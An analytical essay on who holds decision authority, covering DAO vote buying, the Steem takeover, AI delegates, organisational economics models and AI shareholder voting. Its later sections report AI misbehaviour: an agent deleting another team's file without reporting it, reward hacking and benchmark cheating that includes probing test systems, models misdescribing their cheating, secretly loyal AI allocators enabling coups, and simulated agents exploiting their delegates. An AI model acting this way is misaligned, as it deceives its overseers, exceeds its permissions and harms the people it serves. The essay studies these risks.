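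According to CryptoSlate's *User spends $10k to control $6.5M in votes on Arbitrum DAO*, one user paid 5 ETH (about $10,000) for the voting power of 19.3 million tokens, more than some of the DAO's best-known delegates had. The user cast these votes for a candidate, who said they had not asked for them and called vote buying "underpriced and risky". In another sale, the voting power of 20.1 million tokens sold for less than $150.

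Votes can be cheap to buy because a small holder's vote is unlikely to decide the result. Suppose a bad proposal would cost a holder 50 dollars, and the holder's tokens have a one in 1,000 chance of deciding the result. Voting against it is worth five cents to that holder, who would therefore gain by selling the vote for more than that, even if the proposal would cost all holders together millions. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, points out that spreading votes among small holders can therefore make bribery cheaper. Concentrating votes is also risky, since an attacker may need to bribe only a few delegates.

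LobbyFi defends its business as transparent, and in its communication thread it promised to publish both how it used its votes and the transaction that bought them. Disclosure does not cancel the purchase, but it helps if opponents have enough time and votes to respond.

Rules against vote buying have been difficult to enforce. *Updating the Code of Conduct & DAO's Procedures* proposed removing Arbitrum's Responsible Voting Policy because vote-buying services had made proper enforcement impossible. AGV, Arbitrum's gaming investment programme, took no position on vote buying itself, but proposed a reconfirmation procedure for its 2026 council elections if purchased votes decided who won a seat. This looks more promising than a ban because it targets the result and doesn't require identifying the buyer. However, it still depends on detecting the purchase, and a strict rule could push sales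 into private deals.

Sealed delegation, which Li and Pournaras have tested only in simulations, would stop vote buyers from checking a delegation before the count but not afterwards. It would also do little against a service that already holds people's votes. A company running AI delegates for a million users would be in a similar position, and it wouldn't have to pay for the votes.

### The Steem takeover

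An attacker can also vote with tokens that belong to other people. On Steem, a blockchain built around a social network, token holders elect "witnesses" who run the blockchain and approve changes to its software. In 2020 the entrepreneur Justin Sun bought Steemit, the company behind Steem, which held a large stock of tokens. The witnesses froze those tokens, but several cryptocurrency exchanges then voted for Sun's candidates with tokens their customers had deposited. The top witnesses lost their places in what Li and Pournaras call a "hostile takeover".

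The voting rule let a group with just over half the votes fill all 20 leading places, because each token could support up to 30 candidates at full strength. If each token had counted for only one candidate, the same group could have expected to fill about half of those places.

Sun's opponents eventually left by copying the blockchain under a new name, Hive, and excluding Steemit's tokens from the copy. Hive also made newly committed tokens wait 30 days before counting in witness elections, which gives depositors and other voters time to react. Copying worked because the network was software, so residents of a town could not escape an unwanted allocator the same way.

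EconoTimes' *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control* (2026) cites a blockchain researcher, Spreek, who said a last-minute ballot gave an attacker control of Hifi Finance's DAO. About a million dollars in collateral moved. A delay before a vote takes effect gives people time to react and can prevent this kind of loss, but only if someone is monitoring the votes.

### What people tell their AI delegates

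A voter can influence an AI delegate by deciding what to tell it. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, model two people who each have an AI representative. Person *m* wants a decision θ<sub>*m*</sub> on a numerical scale, such as how much to spend. The AI starts with a general assumption, μ, about what people want. If person *m* reveals a share α<sub>*m*</sub> of their information, the AI's estimate is on average

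$$E[\theta'_m]=\lambda(\alpha_m)\,\theta_m+[1-\lambda(\alpha_m)]\,\mu,$$

where λ rises from zero to one as the person reveals more. The decision, θ<sub>*T*</sub>, is the average of the two estimates. Each person tries to minimize

$$L_m=(\theta_m-\theta_T)^2+c(\alpha_m),$$

which adds the cost of revealing information, *c*, to the squared distance between the decision and what they want.

In equilibrium, nobody reveals everything, partly because the model assigns an infinite penalty to full disclosure. People reveal more when they want to move the decision in opposite directions from the AI's assumption than when they want to move it the same way, because opponents compete, while people on the same side rely partly on each other to reveal information.

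The table applies one of Chen and colleagues' numerical versions, with λ(α) = α and *c*(α) = −ln(1 − α), to an AI that assumes everyone wants 5.

| What the two people want | Shares they reveal | Decision through AI | Decision if both state their wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 2 | 89% and 89% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 8 and 8 | 67% and 67% | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| 8 and 6 | 81% and 0% | 6.2 | 7.0 |

In the second case, two people who agree completely get a decision that neither wants. In the third, the person who wants 6 tells the AI nothing and gets almost exactly 6, because the AI's assumption is already close to their view. Whoever sets that assumption therefore influences the result, and people whose views are far from it have to do more work to be represented.

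Chen and colleagues find that people reveal more to an AI when informing it is easier, which would reduce these errors. Even with the errors, AI representatives can be worthwhile if taking part in person is burdensome enough. These results come from mathematics and numerical examples, without human participants.

People in the model can withhold information but cannot lie. If the result is the average of people's positions, someone can gain by lying. Suppose three people want 2, 6 and 8, and their agents report these numbers accurately. The average is 5.3. If the third person claims to want 16, the average becomes 8, which is what that person wanted. Using the median prevents this, because it is 6 whether the third person claims 8 or 16, and that person can only move it down. This protection holds for any choice on a single scale if people prefer results closer to their own position. In a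 majority vote between two options, misleading one's own agent can't help either.

Agents that negotiate may also be harder to exploit than a simple average. In Anthis and colleagues' simulated budget discussions, exaggerated numbers gave people less influence than accurate ones. But no comparable theorem guarantees that lying will fail there, and a person who learns how a particular model negotiates may find a lie that works.

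## Allocating authority inside companies

Few company owners make every decision themselves because, as Jensen and Meckling noted, much of the knowledge they would need is hard to transfer. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) starts from the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that no central planner could gather such knowledge. People also put more work into decisions they control, because nobody else can discard their conclusions.

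### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. A boss who can overrule an employee but hasn't studied the proposal will usually approve it, because an alternative chosen blindly could be worse. The employee then has real authority without formal authority.

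In their model, a boss and an employee choose among projects whose value neither knows at first. The boss's favourite earns the company a profit of *B*, and the employee's favourite gives the employee a private benefit of *b*, such as easier work or better career prospects. The company earns only α*B* if the employee's favourite goes ahead, and the employee gets only β*b* if the boss's does. Both α and β are at most one, and higher values mean the two sides want more similar things. The boss learns what the projects are worth with probability *E* and the employee with probability *e*, and each must work to raise that probability.

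When the boss has formal authority, the employee can expect, before subtracting the cost of the work,

$$E\beta b+(1-E)\,e\,b.$$

When the employee has it, this becomes

$$e\,b+(1-e)\,E\beta b.$$

An extra unit of *e* is therefore worth (1 − *E*)*b* to the employee when the company holds the right to decide, and (1 − β*E*)*b* when the employee holds it. If *E* is 0.5 and β is 0.4, holding the right raises that value from 0.5*b* to 0.8*b*, so the employee investigates more. The company loses whenever both sides know what the projects are worth, because it then earns α*B* instead of *B*.

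Aghion and Tirole also work out which decisions a company should hand over if it does so to make jobs more attractive, treating everyone's effort as fixed. It should keep a decision when

$$B(1-\alpha)>\mu\,b(1-\beta),$$

where μ is the value to the company of giving the employee one more unit of benefit. Headquarters tend to keep advertising and bargaining with unions, which affect every division, and to leave purchasing and manufacturing to the divisions. An allocator that assigned decisions by competence alone would miss half of this comparison, because it would ignore how much each decision matters to the people doing the work.

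Bosses with too many subordinates cannot study every proposal, which gives the subordinates real authority and a reason to show initiative. AI could change that in opposite ways. If it analyses every proposal for the boss, the boss is no longer overloaded and employees can expect more interference. If it writes the proposals, it gains the real authority that employees used to have. A manager who receives 200 AI recommendations a week and has time to study 20 has formal authority over all 200 but real authority over only about a tenth.

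### How AI could centralize decisions

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI weakens both of the usual obstacles to central control. It can turn local knowledge into data that headquarters can copy, and it can process far more of that data than any group of managers can.

Their basic model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two cafés in a chain. Everyone invests effort and then shares the proceeds. Let λ be the factor by which a manager's effort becomes more valuable when headquarters directs both cafés together. Let *a* be the share of the value of that effort that a manager could realize without headquarters. (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig write α for this share.)

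Each party receives its Shapley value, the average of what it would add if the three joined in random order. In half of the possible orders, the manager joins before headquarters and would have to work alone. In a sixth, the manager joins headquarters before the other manager does. In the remaining third, the manager joins last, and it makes no difference who owns the cafés. The part of the manager's reward that depends on ownership is therefore proportional to λ/6 if headquarters owns both cafés and to 1/6 + *a*/2 if the managers own them. Central ownership motivates managers more when

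$$\lambda>1+3a.$$

Central ownership never weakens headquarters' incentives, so this condition is enough to make it the better arrangement. If a manager could realize 20% of the value alone, coordination would have to make effort more than 60% more valuable to meet the condition. Central ownership can also be better when the condition fails, for example if headquarters' effort matters much more than the managers' effort.

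The model represents Hayek's objection as knowledge that only the local manager can hold. Headquarters then cannot run a café without its manager, so the gains from coordinating the two cafés no longer affect the bargaining, and local ownership is better. Once AI makes the knowledge transferable, the original condition applies again.

Headquarters must also be able to process what it learns. With *N* local managers and the capacity to coordinate *K* of their businesses, the condition becomes

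$$\lambda>\frac{N}{K}\left(1+\frac{N+1}{N-1}\,a\right).$$

In a chain of 100 cafés with *a* = 0.3, coordination must make effort about 6.5 times as valuable if headquarters can handle 20 cafés, but only 1.6 times as valuable if it can handle 80.

The early evidence comes mostly from retailing. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used an expert system at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers came to decide what each store stocked. The four largest US retailers' share of sales rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40%. Companies that invest more in information technology have also tended to grow larger.

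The Mrs. Fields and Walmart cases show decisions moving to the centre. The market shares are weaker evidence of this shift, since a chain can double in size and still let its store managers choose their stock. Nearly all of this evidence predates current AI, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that past trends may not predict what more powerful systems will do.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also discuss forces that work against centralization. Local staff may still notice things that no database contains, a system trained on common cases may fail on rare ones, and laws may require a human to decide. An AI assistant could also give a café manager, for example, purchasing knowledge that only headquarters used to have, which would make local control more practical. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect companies to centralize where coordination matters a great deal, but many businesses may not meet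 that condition.

Aghion and Tirole's model suggests another obstacle, which is that employees may withhold information from their boss. An employee under the boss's authority gains from a better-informed boss only if β is greater than *e*. If their interests differ and the employee already has a good chance of getting a favourite project approved, the employee does better by keeping quiet. An employee with formal authority has no such reason to keep quiet. Taking decisions away from local staff could therefore cut off some of the knowledge that made central control attractive. AI can get around part of this problem by learning from sales records and transcripts of conversations, but these mostly leave out what people noticed and kept to themselves.

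### What happens to employees' judgment

In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) replace the boss's research in Aghion and Tirole's model with an AI system. The AI finds the company's best project with probability *E*, at no extra cost. Employees then have less reason to investigate, because the AI often makes their work unnecessary. This effect, which Athey and colleagues compare to falling asleep at the wheel, is strongest when the AI has formal authority.

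The next table applies one of their cost formulas to a case where the employee's favourite project earns 90% of the maximum profit and the company's favourite project gives the employee half of the maximum private benefit. The table shows profits as percentages of the maximum.

| Chance that the AI finds the best project | Employee's chance of finding a project if the AI decides | Profit if the AI decides | Employee's chance if the employee decides | Profit if the employee decides |
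|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 100% | 90.0% |
| 40% | 60% | 72.4% | 80% | 80.0% |
| 80% | 20% | 83.6% | 60% | 86.0% |
| 90% | 10% | 90.9% | 55% | 90.0% |
| 100% | 0% | 100.0% | 50% | 95.0% |

An AI that finds the best project 80% of the time leaves this company worse off than having no AI, whoever has authority. If it finds the best project more than about 89% of the time, the company does best by letting it decide. The example assumes a highly diligent employee who would always find a good project without help. A less diligent employee would have less effort to cut, so a weaker AI would be worth installing.

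Athey and colleagues conclude that a company may rationally choose a less reliable AI than it could afford. If the employee has authority, the company may even prefer an AI whose suggestions the employee dislikes, because the employee will then work harder to avoid needing them. This follows from the model, but such a system would be strange to build. Employees might ignore it even when it is right. That cannot happen in the model, where employees are assumed to accept the AI's suggestion whenever they have found nothing themselves.

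The two models differ on how central control affects effort. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, coordination makes a manager's effort more valuable, so central control can motivate managers. In Athey and colleagues' model, the AI does the same job as the employee, so each improvement in the AI makes the employee's effort less valuable. A café manager who recruits good staff may gain from an AI that plans deliveries, while a loan officer who only judges applications may stop reading them once an AI scores them.

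Neither paper tests its prediction about effort on employees, and there is little other research on the question. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) reviewed 120 papers on human-centred workplaces and found only 14 that dealt directly with who holds decision authority.

### A rule for weighting AI advice

A company doesn't have to choose between obeying an AI and ignoring it. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes an allocation rule that blends the AI's recommendation with that of an existing, validated process and changes the blend over time:

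$$u_t=w_t\,u_t^{\mathrm{AI}}+(1-w_t)\,u_t^{\mathrm{ref}}.$$

Here *w<sub>t</sub>* is the AI's weight at time *t*, between zero and one. If the AI's weight is 0.25 and it recommends putting 80% of a fund in shares while the existing process recommends 40%, the fund puts 50% in shares. The method suits quantities that a company can average, but it would not work for a yes-or-no decision such as a merger.

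The software sets the weight in four steps:

1. The AI gives its recommendation and estimates how likely each possible state of the world is, such as a calm market or a crisis.
2. The software combines these estimates with its earlier beliefs by Bayes' rule. If *m<sub>i</sub>* is the probability it had expected for state *i* and *q<sub>i</sub>* is the AI's estimate, the new belief *b<sub>i</sub>* is proportional to *q<sub>i</sub>m<sub>i</sub>*.
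3. It calculates a risk score called Belief-at-Risk.
4. It chooses the weight with the best long-run balance between expected returns and several penalties. The penalties cover financial risk, the AI's weight multiplied by Belief-at-Risk, departures from the existing process, and the cost of intervening.

Belief-at-Risk is

$$\mathrm{BaR}=H(1+D)\,C,$$

where *H* measures how uncertain the beliefs are, *D* how much they have just changed, and *C* the loss to expect if they are right. Suppose the software has a settled belief that the chance of a crisis is 20%, and a crisis would cost one unit. The score is 0.14. The AI then reports a 70% chance of a crisis. The software's belief rises to 37%, and the score rises to 0.38.

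In this example, an AI that correctly warns of a crisis raises the penalty on its own weight, so the company may listen to it less when its warning is most useful. The rule also penalizes departures from the existing process but not that process's own mistakes.

Dixon tested the policy in simulated markets, with 500 runs for each kind of AI. The table gives average annual growth.

| Kind of AI | Existing process alone | AI alone | Blend |
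|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Fails partway through | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Perfect | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

The rule works well at limiting losses when the AI fails, with the largest fall in the fund's value averaging 12.5% with the blend, compared with 34.8% with the AI alone. But the blend also gives up much of the benefit of a good AI. It captured only about a third of the extra growth that a perfect AI offered.

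In a separate comparison with five simpler rules, Dixon's policy scored highest for three of four kinds of AI. For the fourth, an AI that was always poor, a rule that quickly reduced the AI's weight scored slightly higher. The comparison favoured Dixon's policy because the score penalized giving authority to AI in risky conditions, which the policy is designed to avoid.

The results on historical market data are less encouraging. Dixon measured them with the Sharpe ratio, which compares returns with their volatility. With the most reliable version of the AI, the ratio was 1.56 for the AI alone and 0.39 for the blend. In another test, Dixon gradually improved the AI's evidence and recommendations. The AI's weight rose from 0.26 to 0.76, but the blend's Sharpe ratio fell from 1.54 to −0.08. Dixon treats the test as a success because the weight rose as intended. A company that gave an AI more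 authority as its evidence improved would also want better results.

The rule bases the AI's weight on evidence and past reliability, so changing only its stated confidence left that weight exactly the same. This feature is worth keeping whatever the returns, because it prevents an AI from gaining authority just by sounding sure of itself.

### Believability at Bridgewater

Under Dixon's rule, the company sets the penalties, and whoever sets them can raise or lower the AI's weight without changing the AI itself. The hedge fund Bridgewater is a disputed example of what can happen when the person in charge dislikes an allocation rule's results.

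Employees at Bridgewater rated one another, and software turned the ratings into "believability" scores in different categories. People with higher scores had more weight in decisions. Like the log-odds rule, the system was meant to give more weight to people with better judgment, but the scores depended heavily on colleagues' opinions and so had no fixed relation to a person's probability of being right.

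In *The Fund*, a 2023 book about Bridgewater, the *New York Times* reporter Rob Copeland writes that the firm's founder, Ray Dalio, was irritated to find that he did not rank highest for believability. An employee named McDowell told him that the system was working because it was finding talent in the ranks, as Dalio had wanted. Dalio asked why believability did not "cascade" from him. McDowell then had a subordinate program a rule that made Dalio the baseline for believability in nearly all important categories. After that, according to Copeland, negative ratings from colleagues could not lower Dalio's score. The Deep Dive's *Ray Dalio Couldn’t Stand Not Being the Most ‘Believable’ Person at Bridgewater* repeats the claim and reports that Dalio's lawyers tried to stop the book's publication.

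Dalio rejects the whole book, calling it "fiction, created as fact" (Fortune, 2023), but this denial does not specifically address the rating rule. The story therefore rests on Copeland's reporting.

If the account is accurate, the change gave the founder more voting weight and stopped colleagues' ratings from reducing it. Suppose votes are weighted by colleagues' average ratings, and the founder averages 4 out of 10 while an analyst averages 8. The analyst's vote counts twice as much as the founder's. If a rule fixes the founder's score at 10, the founder outweighs the analyst, and no later rating can reverse that. If other people's scores also depend on the founder's opinion of them, the founder influences how much their votes count too, and the weights can become self-reinforcing. Employees would still see a score that looked like the result of everyone's ratings.

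The case also illustrates the difference between formal and real authority. The ratings gave employees some real authority, but Dalio, in Copeland's account, could get the formula rewritten. To object, an employee would have needed a way to see the change and some protection for complaining. Copeland's excerpt in Fortune, *Billionaire Ray Dalio’s firing of a future Fortune 500 CEO revealed* (2023), describes how Dalio fired Larry Culp, who later ran General Electric, after Culp criticized the firm's "Principles". Where employees risk being fired for criticism, peer ratings will be poor evidence of what they think of their boss.

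### Liquid democracy at Google

*Google Votes* (Hardt and Lopes, 2015) describes a three-year trial of liquid democracy on Google's internal social network. The system let employees choose whom to empower, without a central score. A small group of engineers built it in working time that Google let them spend on their own projects.

Anyone creating a vote gave it one category, such as "food" or "events", and employees could choose a different delegate for each category. A personal page showed each employee every vote that someone else had cast on their behalf. Employees could advertise for delegations and include a link to their voting record.

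A company can solve some problems that trouble online communities. Google verified voters' identities with its employee database, which ruled out the fake accounts that can overwhelm an open system. Its voting software also hid running totals until voting closed and shuffled the options for each voter, which reduced the advantage of early popularity or being listed first.

Other choices still gave influence to whoever set up a vote. Each issue had a single category, which determined which delegations applied. If employees delegated "food" votes to a chef and "IT" votes to an engineer, their votes on a proposal for ordering screens in the canteen could go to either person, depending on its label. The creator also chose the counting method. Hardt and Lopes compared two ways of counting ranked ballots, the Schulze method and the Borda count, on 194 issues and found different winners on 21 of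 them. An AI system that labelled issues or chose counting methods would have the same kind of influence without altering anyone's voting weight.

Hardt and Lopes also proposed a "Golden Rule" of liquid democracy, that people who give someone their vote can see what that person does with it. Google went further and made all votes visible to all employees, which let people check their delegates but also let managers see how their staff voted. *The Liquid Democracy Journal Issue004* objects that the minimum version of the rule, which would publish only ballots that carry delegated votes, provides neither full verification nor secrecy, since Google could still know how everyone voted. The lack of secrecy matters little when employees choose unsweetened teas for a food fair, one of the votes Hardt and Lopes describe, but it would matter a great deal in a vote on pay or on a manager's performance.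 An AI allocator run by the employer would add a record of whom each employee trusts.

The trial shows that a large company can run liquid democracy on software its employees already use. It did not test whether the decisions were better, and no AI chose the delegates.

### AI in shareholder votes

Shareholders have formal authority over some company decisions, such as electing directors and approving mergers. Many invest through mutual funds, whose managers cast the votes. Some large managers now let investors choose a voting policy, but in one Vanguard pilot, only 2% of eligible investors did so. Each policy also covers many issues together, so an investor who wants strict climate rules everywhere except in their own industry has no suitable choice.

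Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, propose giving each investor an AI delegate that learns their preferences from questions and interviews. For each proposal *k*, it estimates the probability π<sub>*ik*</sub> that investor *i* would vote in favour. The fund then weights these estimates by the amounts invested, *s<sub>i</sub>*:

$$\text{support}_k=\sum_i\frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}\,\pi_{ik}.$$

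Fulay and colleagues leave open whether to round each AI delegate's estimate to a yes or a no before adding them up. Suppose three investors hold 45%, 30% and 25% of a fund, and their delegates put their chances of supporting a proposal at 90%, 40% and 40%. Weighted by their holdings, support is 62.5% without rounding and 45% with it. The fund could split its votes in those proportions or cast them all with the majority. Under the second method, rounding would switch all the fund's votes from for to against, although no investor's preferences had changed.

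AI delegates might eventually predict how investors would vote with more time and knowledge. This could help investors who care about an issue but cannot read hundreds of proposals. It would also make mistakes harder to detect, because an investor's actual vote could no longer prove a prediction wrong. Any mismatch could be attributed to the investor's lack of information.

Fulay and colleagues want investors to receive an explanation of each vote and to correct their delegate. On Habermolt, few users ever made such corrections, and people who ignore fund voting now may be no more attentive. They call AI representatives incorruptible, which is too strong because the fund manager could choose the model and its instructions. If thousands of delegates run on the same model, their errors may also be correlated. The paper sets out a research plan and has no results from real investors yet. An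 inexpensive first test would be to compare the AI's predictions with votes investors had already cast.

Asset managers' known uses of AI in 2026 are more modest. According to Braswell and colleagues, JPMorgan's Proxy IQ advises portfolio managers but does not cast votes. It also gives JPMorgan's clients no say in individual votes.

Formal authority therefore stays with the portfolio managers. How much real authority they keep depends on whether they study the proposals, as in Aghion and Tirole's model. The share of recommendations they reject would be a poor measure of this by itself, because a low share could mean that the advice is good or that nobody checks it. JPMorgan could tell which by asking managers to record their own decisions on a random sample of proposals before seeing the AI's recommendations.

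## When the allocator pursues the wrong goal

Suppose the flood committee's allocator keeps giving more weight to members who favour the pumps. The committee may have told it to reward engineering qualifications, which supporters of the pumps happen to have. In that case the allocator is following its instructions, but the committee chose a bad measure of merit. Or the committee may have told it to reward sound judgment, but the allocator learned in training to reward people who agree with its answers. Or a pump manufacturer may run the allocator and have secretly trained it to favour the pumps' supporters. The weights could be identical in all three cases, but the committee would have to change the measure in the first, the AI in the second and the operator in the third.

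### Rewarding the wrong thing

*QOC DAO* (Jansen and Verdot, 2025) proposes handing a DAO's decisions to AI in stages. Members agree on a question, a list of options and a set of published, weighted criteria. At first, people score the options. Then AI agents score them while people keep the final say, and eventually the agents decide.

Publishing the criteria makes a bad measure easier to find. Suppose the sea wall scores 8 for protection and 4 for cost, and the pumps score 5 and 8. If protection gets 60% of the weight, the wall scores higher overall, 6.4 to 6.2. If protection gets 50%, the pumps score higher, 6.5 to 6.0. Members can see that the result depends on this weight, and that they can't determine the right weight by collecting more data about floods. Jansen and Verdot acknowledge that an AI might optimize the wrong metric. They also want statistical tests to flag unusual scores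 as possible manipulation, but an honest member who knows something nobody else does would also give unusual scores.

A measure that was once reliable can also become unreliable. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, gives the example of public comments on a proposed policy. Officials often treat clear structure and polished writing as signs of effort and knowledge of the subject. Once AI drafts most comments, those signs mean little, even if every comment comes from a real person and breaks no rule. Similarly, an allocator that estimated members' competence from their forum posts would end up measuring the quality of their writing software.

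### Weights that reinforce themselves

When nobody knows the correct answers, an allocator may reward people for agreeing with the result instead. Suppose 55 of 100 people always vote one way and 45 always vote the other way. Everyone starts with the same weight, and after each round everyone on the winning side gains 10%. If *M<sub>t</sub>* is the majority's share of the total weight after *t* rounds, then

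$$\frac{M_t}{1-M_t}=\frac{55}{45}\times 1.1^{\,t}.$$

The majority's share rises from 55% to 76% after ten rounds and 89% after twenty, even though nobody has changed their mind or shown any skill. The extra weight matters most when some of the majority later change sides. The last column of the table assumes that all 45 members of the old minority and some of the old majority support a new proposal.

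| Rounds | Majority's share of weight | Most supporters a proposal can have and still lose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 49 of 100 |
| 10 | 76% | 63 of 100 |
| 20 | 89% | 69 of 100 |
| 40 | 98% | 72 of 100 |

After forty rounds, the 45 have so little weight that any 28 of the original 55 can outvote everyone else.

The winning side doesn't need an initial majority. If the group splits 50–50 and a coin toss decides the first round, the side that wins the toss wins every later round and holds 72% of the weight after ten. Littlestone and Warmuth's algorithm also multiplies weights after each round, but it bases the change on the correct answer instead of the group's decision. If the 45 were always right and gained the 10% for that, they would outvote the 55 after three rounds.

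Real groups vote on varied issues, so most people would sometimes win and sometimes lose, and the weights would spread apart more slowly. But people may also change their behaviour when an algorithm classifies them, which changes the data and can lead developers to retrain the algorithm (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026, *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*). For example, members of the minority could protect their weight by voting for the side they expected to win. The records would then show growing agreement, and the allocator would appear to be working well.

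Limiting the highest weight to twice the lowest would cap the majority's share at 71%, but a proposal with 61 supporters could still lose. Resetting everyone to equal weights at fixed intervals would remove the accumulated advantage, but also anything useful the allocator had learned about who has good judgment.

### When the AI learns a different goal

Developers train many AI systems by rewarding results that score well. A system can then learn to get a high score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. An allocator told to raise turnout could similarly strike inactive members off the register. If 400 of 1,000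 members vote, turnout is 40%, and removing 300 of the non-voters raises it to 57%.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, an AI security company, gives the share of test runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In late 2026 the rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. For Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash it was 62.8%, according to Faisal. The choice of model therefore matters a lot. Even the lowest rate would be a problem if it applied independently to each ballot, because an allocator would then have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 ballots.

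There is no evidence that Gray Swan's results would apply to an AI allocator. The tests covered agents doing ordinary tasks, not setting voting weights. An allocator that only calculates a published formula has few shortcuts. The results are more relevant to one that reads members' posts, picks delegates and reports on its own success, because it has many more shortcuts.

Cheating on small tasks may still be a warning sign. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the argument that models that do this are likely to cause more trouble when the stakes are higher. A study that Anthropic published in August offers some support. According to the Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026), Anthropic found that models which learned to cheat during training went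 on to misbehave in more serious ways.

Telling an AI not to cheat reduces cheating but does not eliminate it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. With no warning, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Strict instructions that listed the forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, four models cheated more after a warning, and cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the testing system. Similarly, if a committee forbade its allocator to consider members' opinions, the allocator might use something closely related, such as where members live.

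A committee also cannot rely on asking the AI what it did. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models on cybersecurity tasks without prompting any of them to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five cheated, and that when AISI asked them about it afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI used another language model to detect cheating and treats its figures as lower bounds because that model may have missed some cases. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then took them anyway.

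### How small a bias can be

An allocator with the wrong goal can reverse a close vote by changing the voting weights slightly. If a proposal wins by 52 votes to 48, raising the weights of the 48 by just over 8.3% reverses the result, because 52 divided by 48 is about 1.083. If the allocator also lowers the weights of the 52, it needs to change each weight by only slightly more than 4%. Raising only the losing side's weights, it needs an increase of about 4.1% to reverse a 51–49 vote and just over 50% to reverse a 60–40 vote.

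Competence ratings vary, so a bias of this size is easy to hide. If the standard deviation of honest weights is 30% of their average, chance alone will produce a difference of at least 8.3% between the two sides about one time in six. With 10,000 voters, a difference that large would almost certainly not be due to chance, but it would not prove bias, because one side might know more.

For forecasts, the group could check whether the favoured people were right more often, but it may never find out who was right in a vote on flood defences. An allocator could also leave most votes alone and shift the weights by 8.3% in only the five closest of a year's 100 ballots. The average difference over the year would then be about 0.4%.

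### An allocator that serves its owner

In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson and colleagues (2025) examine how a small group could use AI to seize a country. Coups have always required the cooperation of soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI systems capable of replacing them would remove that obstacle. A head of state or of an AI company could command a workforce with no loyalty to anyone else, or keep the most powerful systems for a small circle. Insiders could also make AI systems secretly loyal to themselves while the systems appeared to serve everyone. Such systems might pass this loyalty on to later systems they helped build.

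The argument's point about secret loyalty applies most directly to an allocator. The owner of a secretly loyal allocator could have it tilt a few close votes, without needing any soldiers. Officials who would resist an open seizure of power might carry out the results because they believed the results were the public's choice. But the allocator would have no force of its own, so its influence would last only as long as people accepted its counts. A DAO has less protection, since its software may move money automatically as soon as a vote passes.

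A comment about *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong argues that anyone attempting such a coup would also make it much easier for a misaligned AI to take power. The plotters would have to trust their AI and could not easily use people to control it. The owner of a secretly loyal allocator would have a milder version of this problem, because they could not have an outside auditor confirm that the system served only them without admitting to the scheme.

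An allocator can also serve its maker's values openly. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that when governments buy AI systems, the rules developers built into them can take authority away from elected officials. A developer might train a model to prefer cautious proposals, publish that preference, and consider it harmless. An allocator built on that model might then rate cautious people as more competent in every town that used it.

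### AI agents that exploited their delegates

In an October 2026 experiment, AI agents had to decide how to treat agents that had delegated to them. Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (*The Delegation Dilemma*, 2026) ran ten simulations, each with 30 agents based on GPT-6 Luna. Agents could stay independent or join a group led by another agent, called a centre. Each group lost a fixed 1 per round, which its members shared equally. An independent agent therefore lost 1 per round, while a delegate in a group of five lost 0.2 as its share, plus 0.6 for giving up control.

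The centre could exploit any of its delegates by taking 0.4 from each one every round. Delegates could not leave for five rounds. The software then removed every exploited delegate from the group. The centre could recruit replacements, and former delegates could later get the chance to return.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues first worked out when the threat of losing a delegate should keep a centre honest. For a group of *m* members, including the centre, the condition is

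$$\alpha\,\delta^{L}\,\frac{\kappa}{m(m-1)}\;\ge\; d\,(1-\delta^{L}).$$

Here κ is the group's cost per round, *d* is the amount the centre takes from one delegate per round, *L* is the number of rounds before the delegate can leave, δ is the probability that the game continues after each round, and α is the probability that exploitation makes the delegate leave for good. The left side falls quickly as the group grows, because one more member hardly changes anyone's share of the cost.

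With the experiment's values, exploiting one delegate for five rounds earns the centre about 1.96 on average. If it permanently loses that delegate, it gives up about 2.26 in a group of seven but only 0.11 in a group of 30. In theory, a centre with more than six delegates gains by exploiting them.

The simulated groups often grew beyond this limit, broke up and formed again. After the first five rounds, centres were exploiting delegates 53% of the time in simulations that started with one large group and 42% in those that started with independent agents. Delegation saved money overall, but the centres took 92% of the gains when agents started out independent. When they started in one group, the centres took 104%, so the delegates would have done better on their own.

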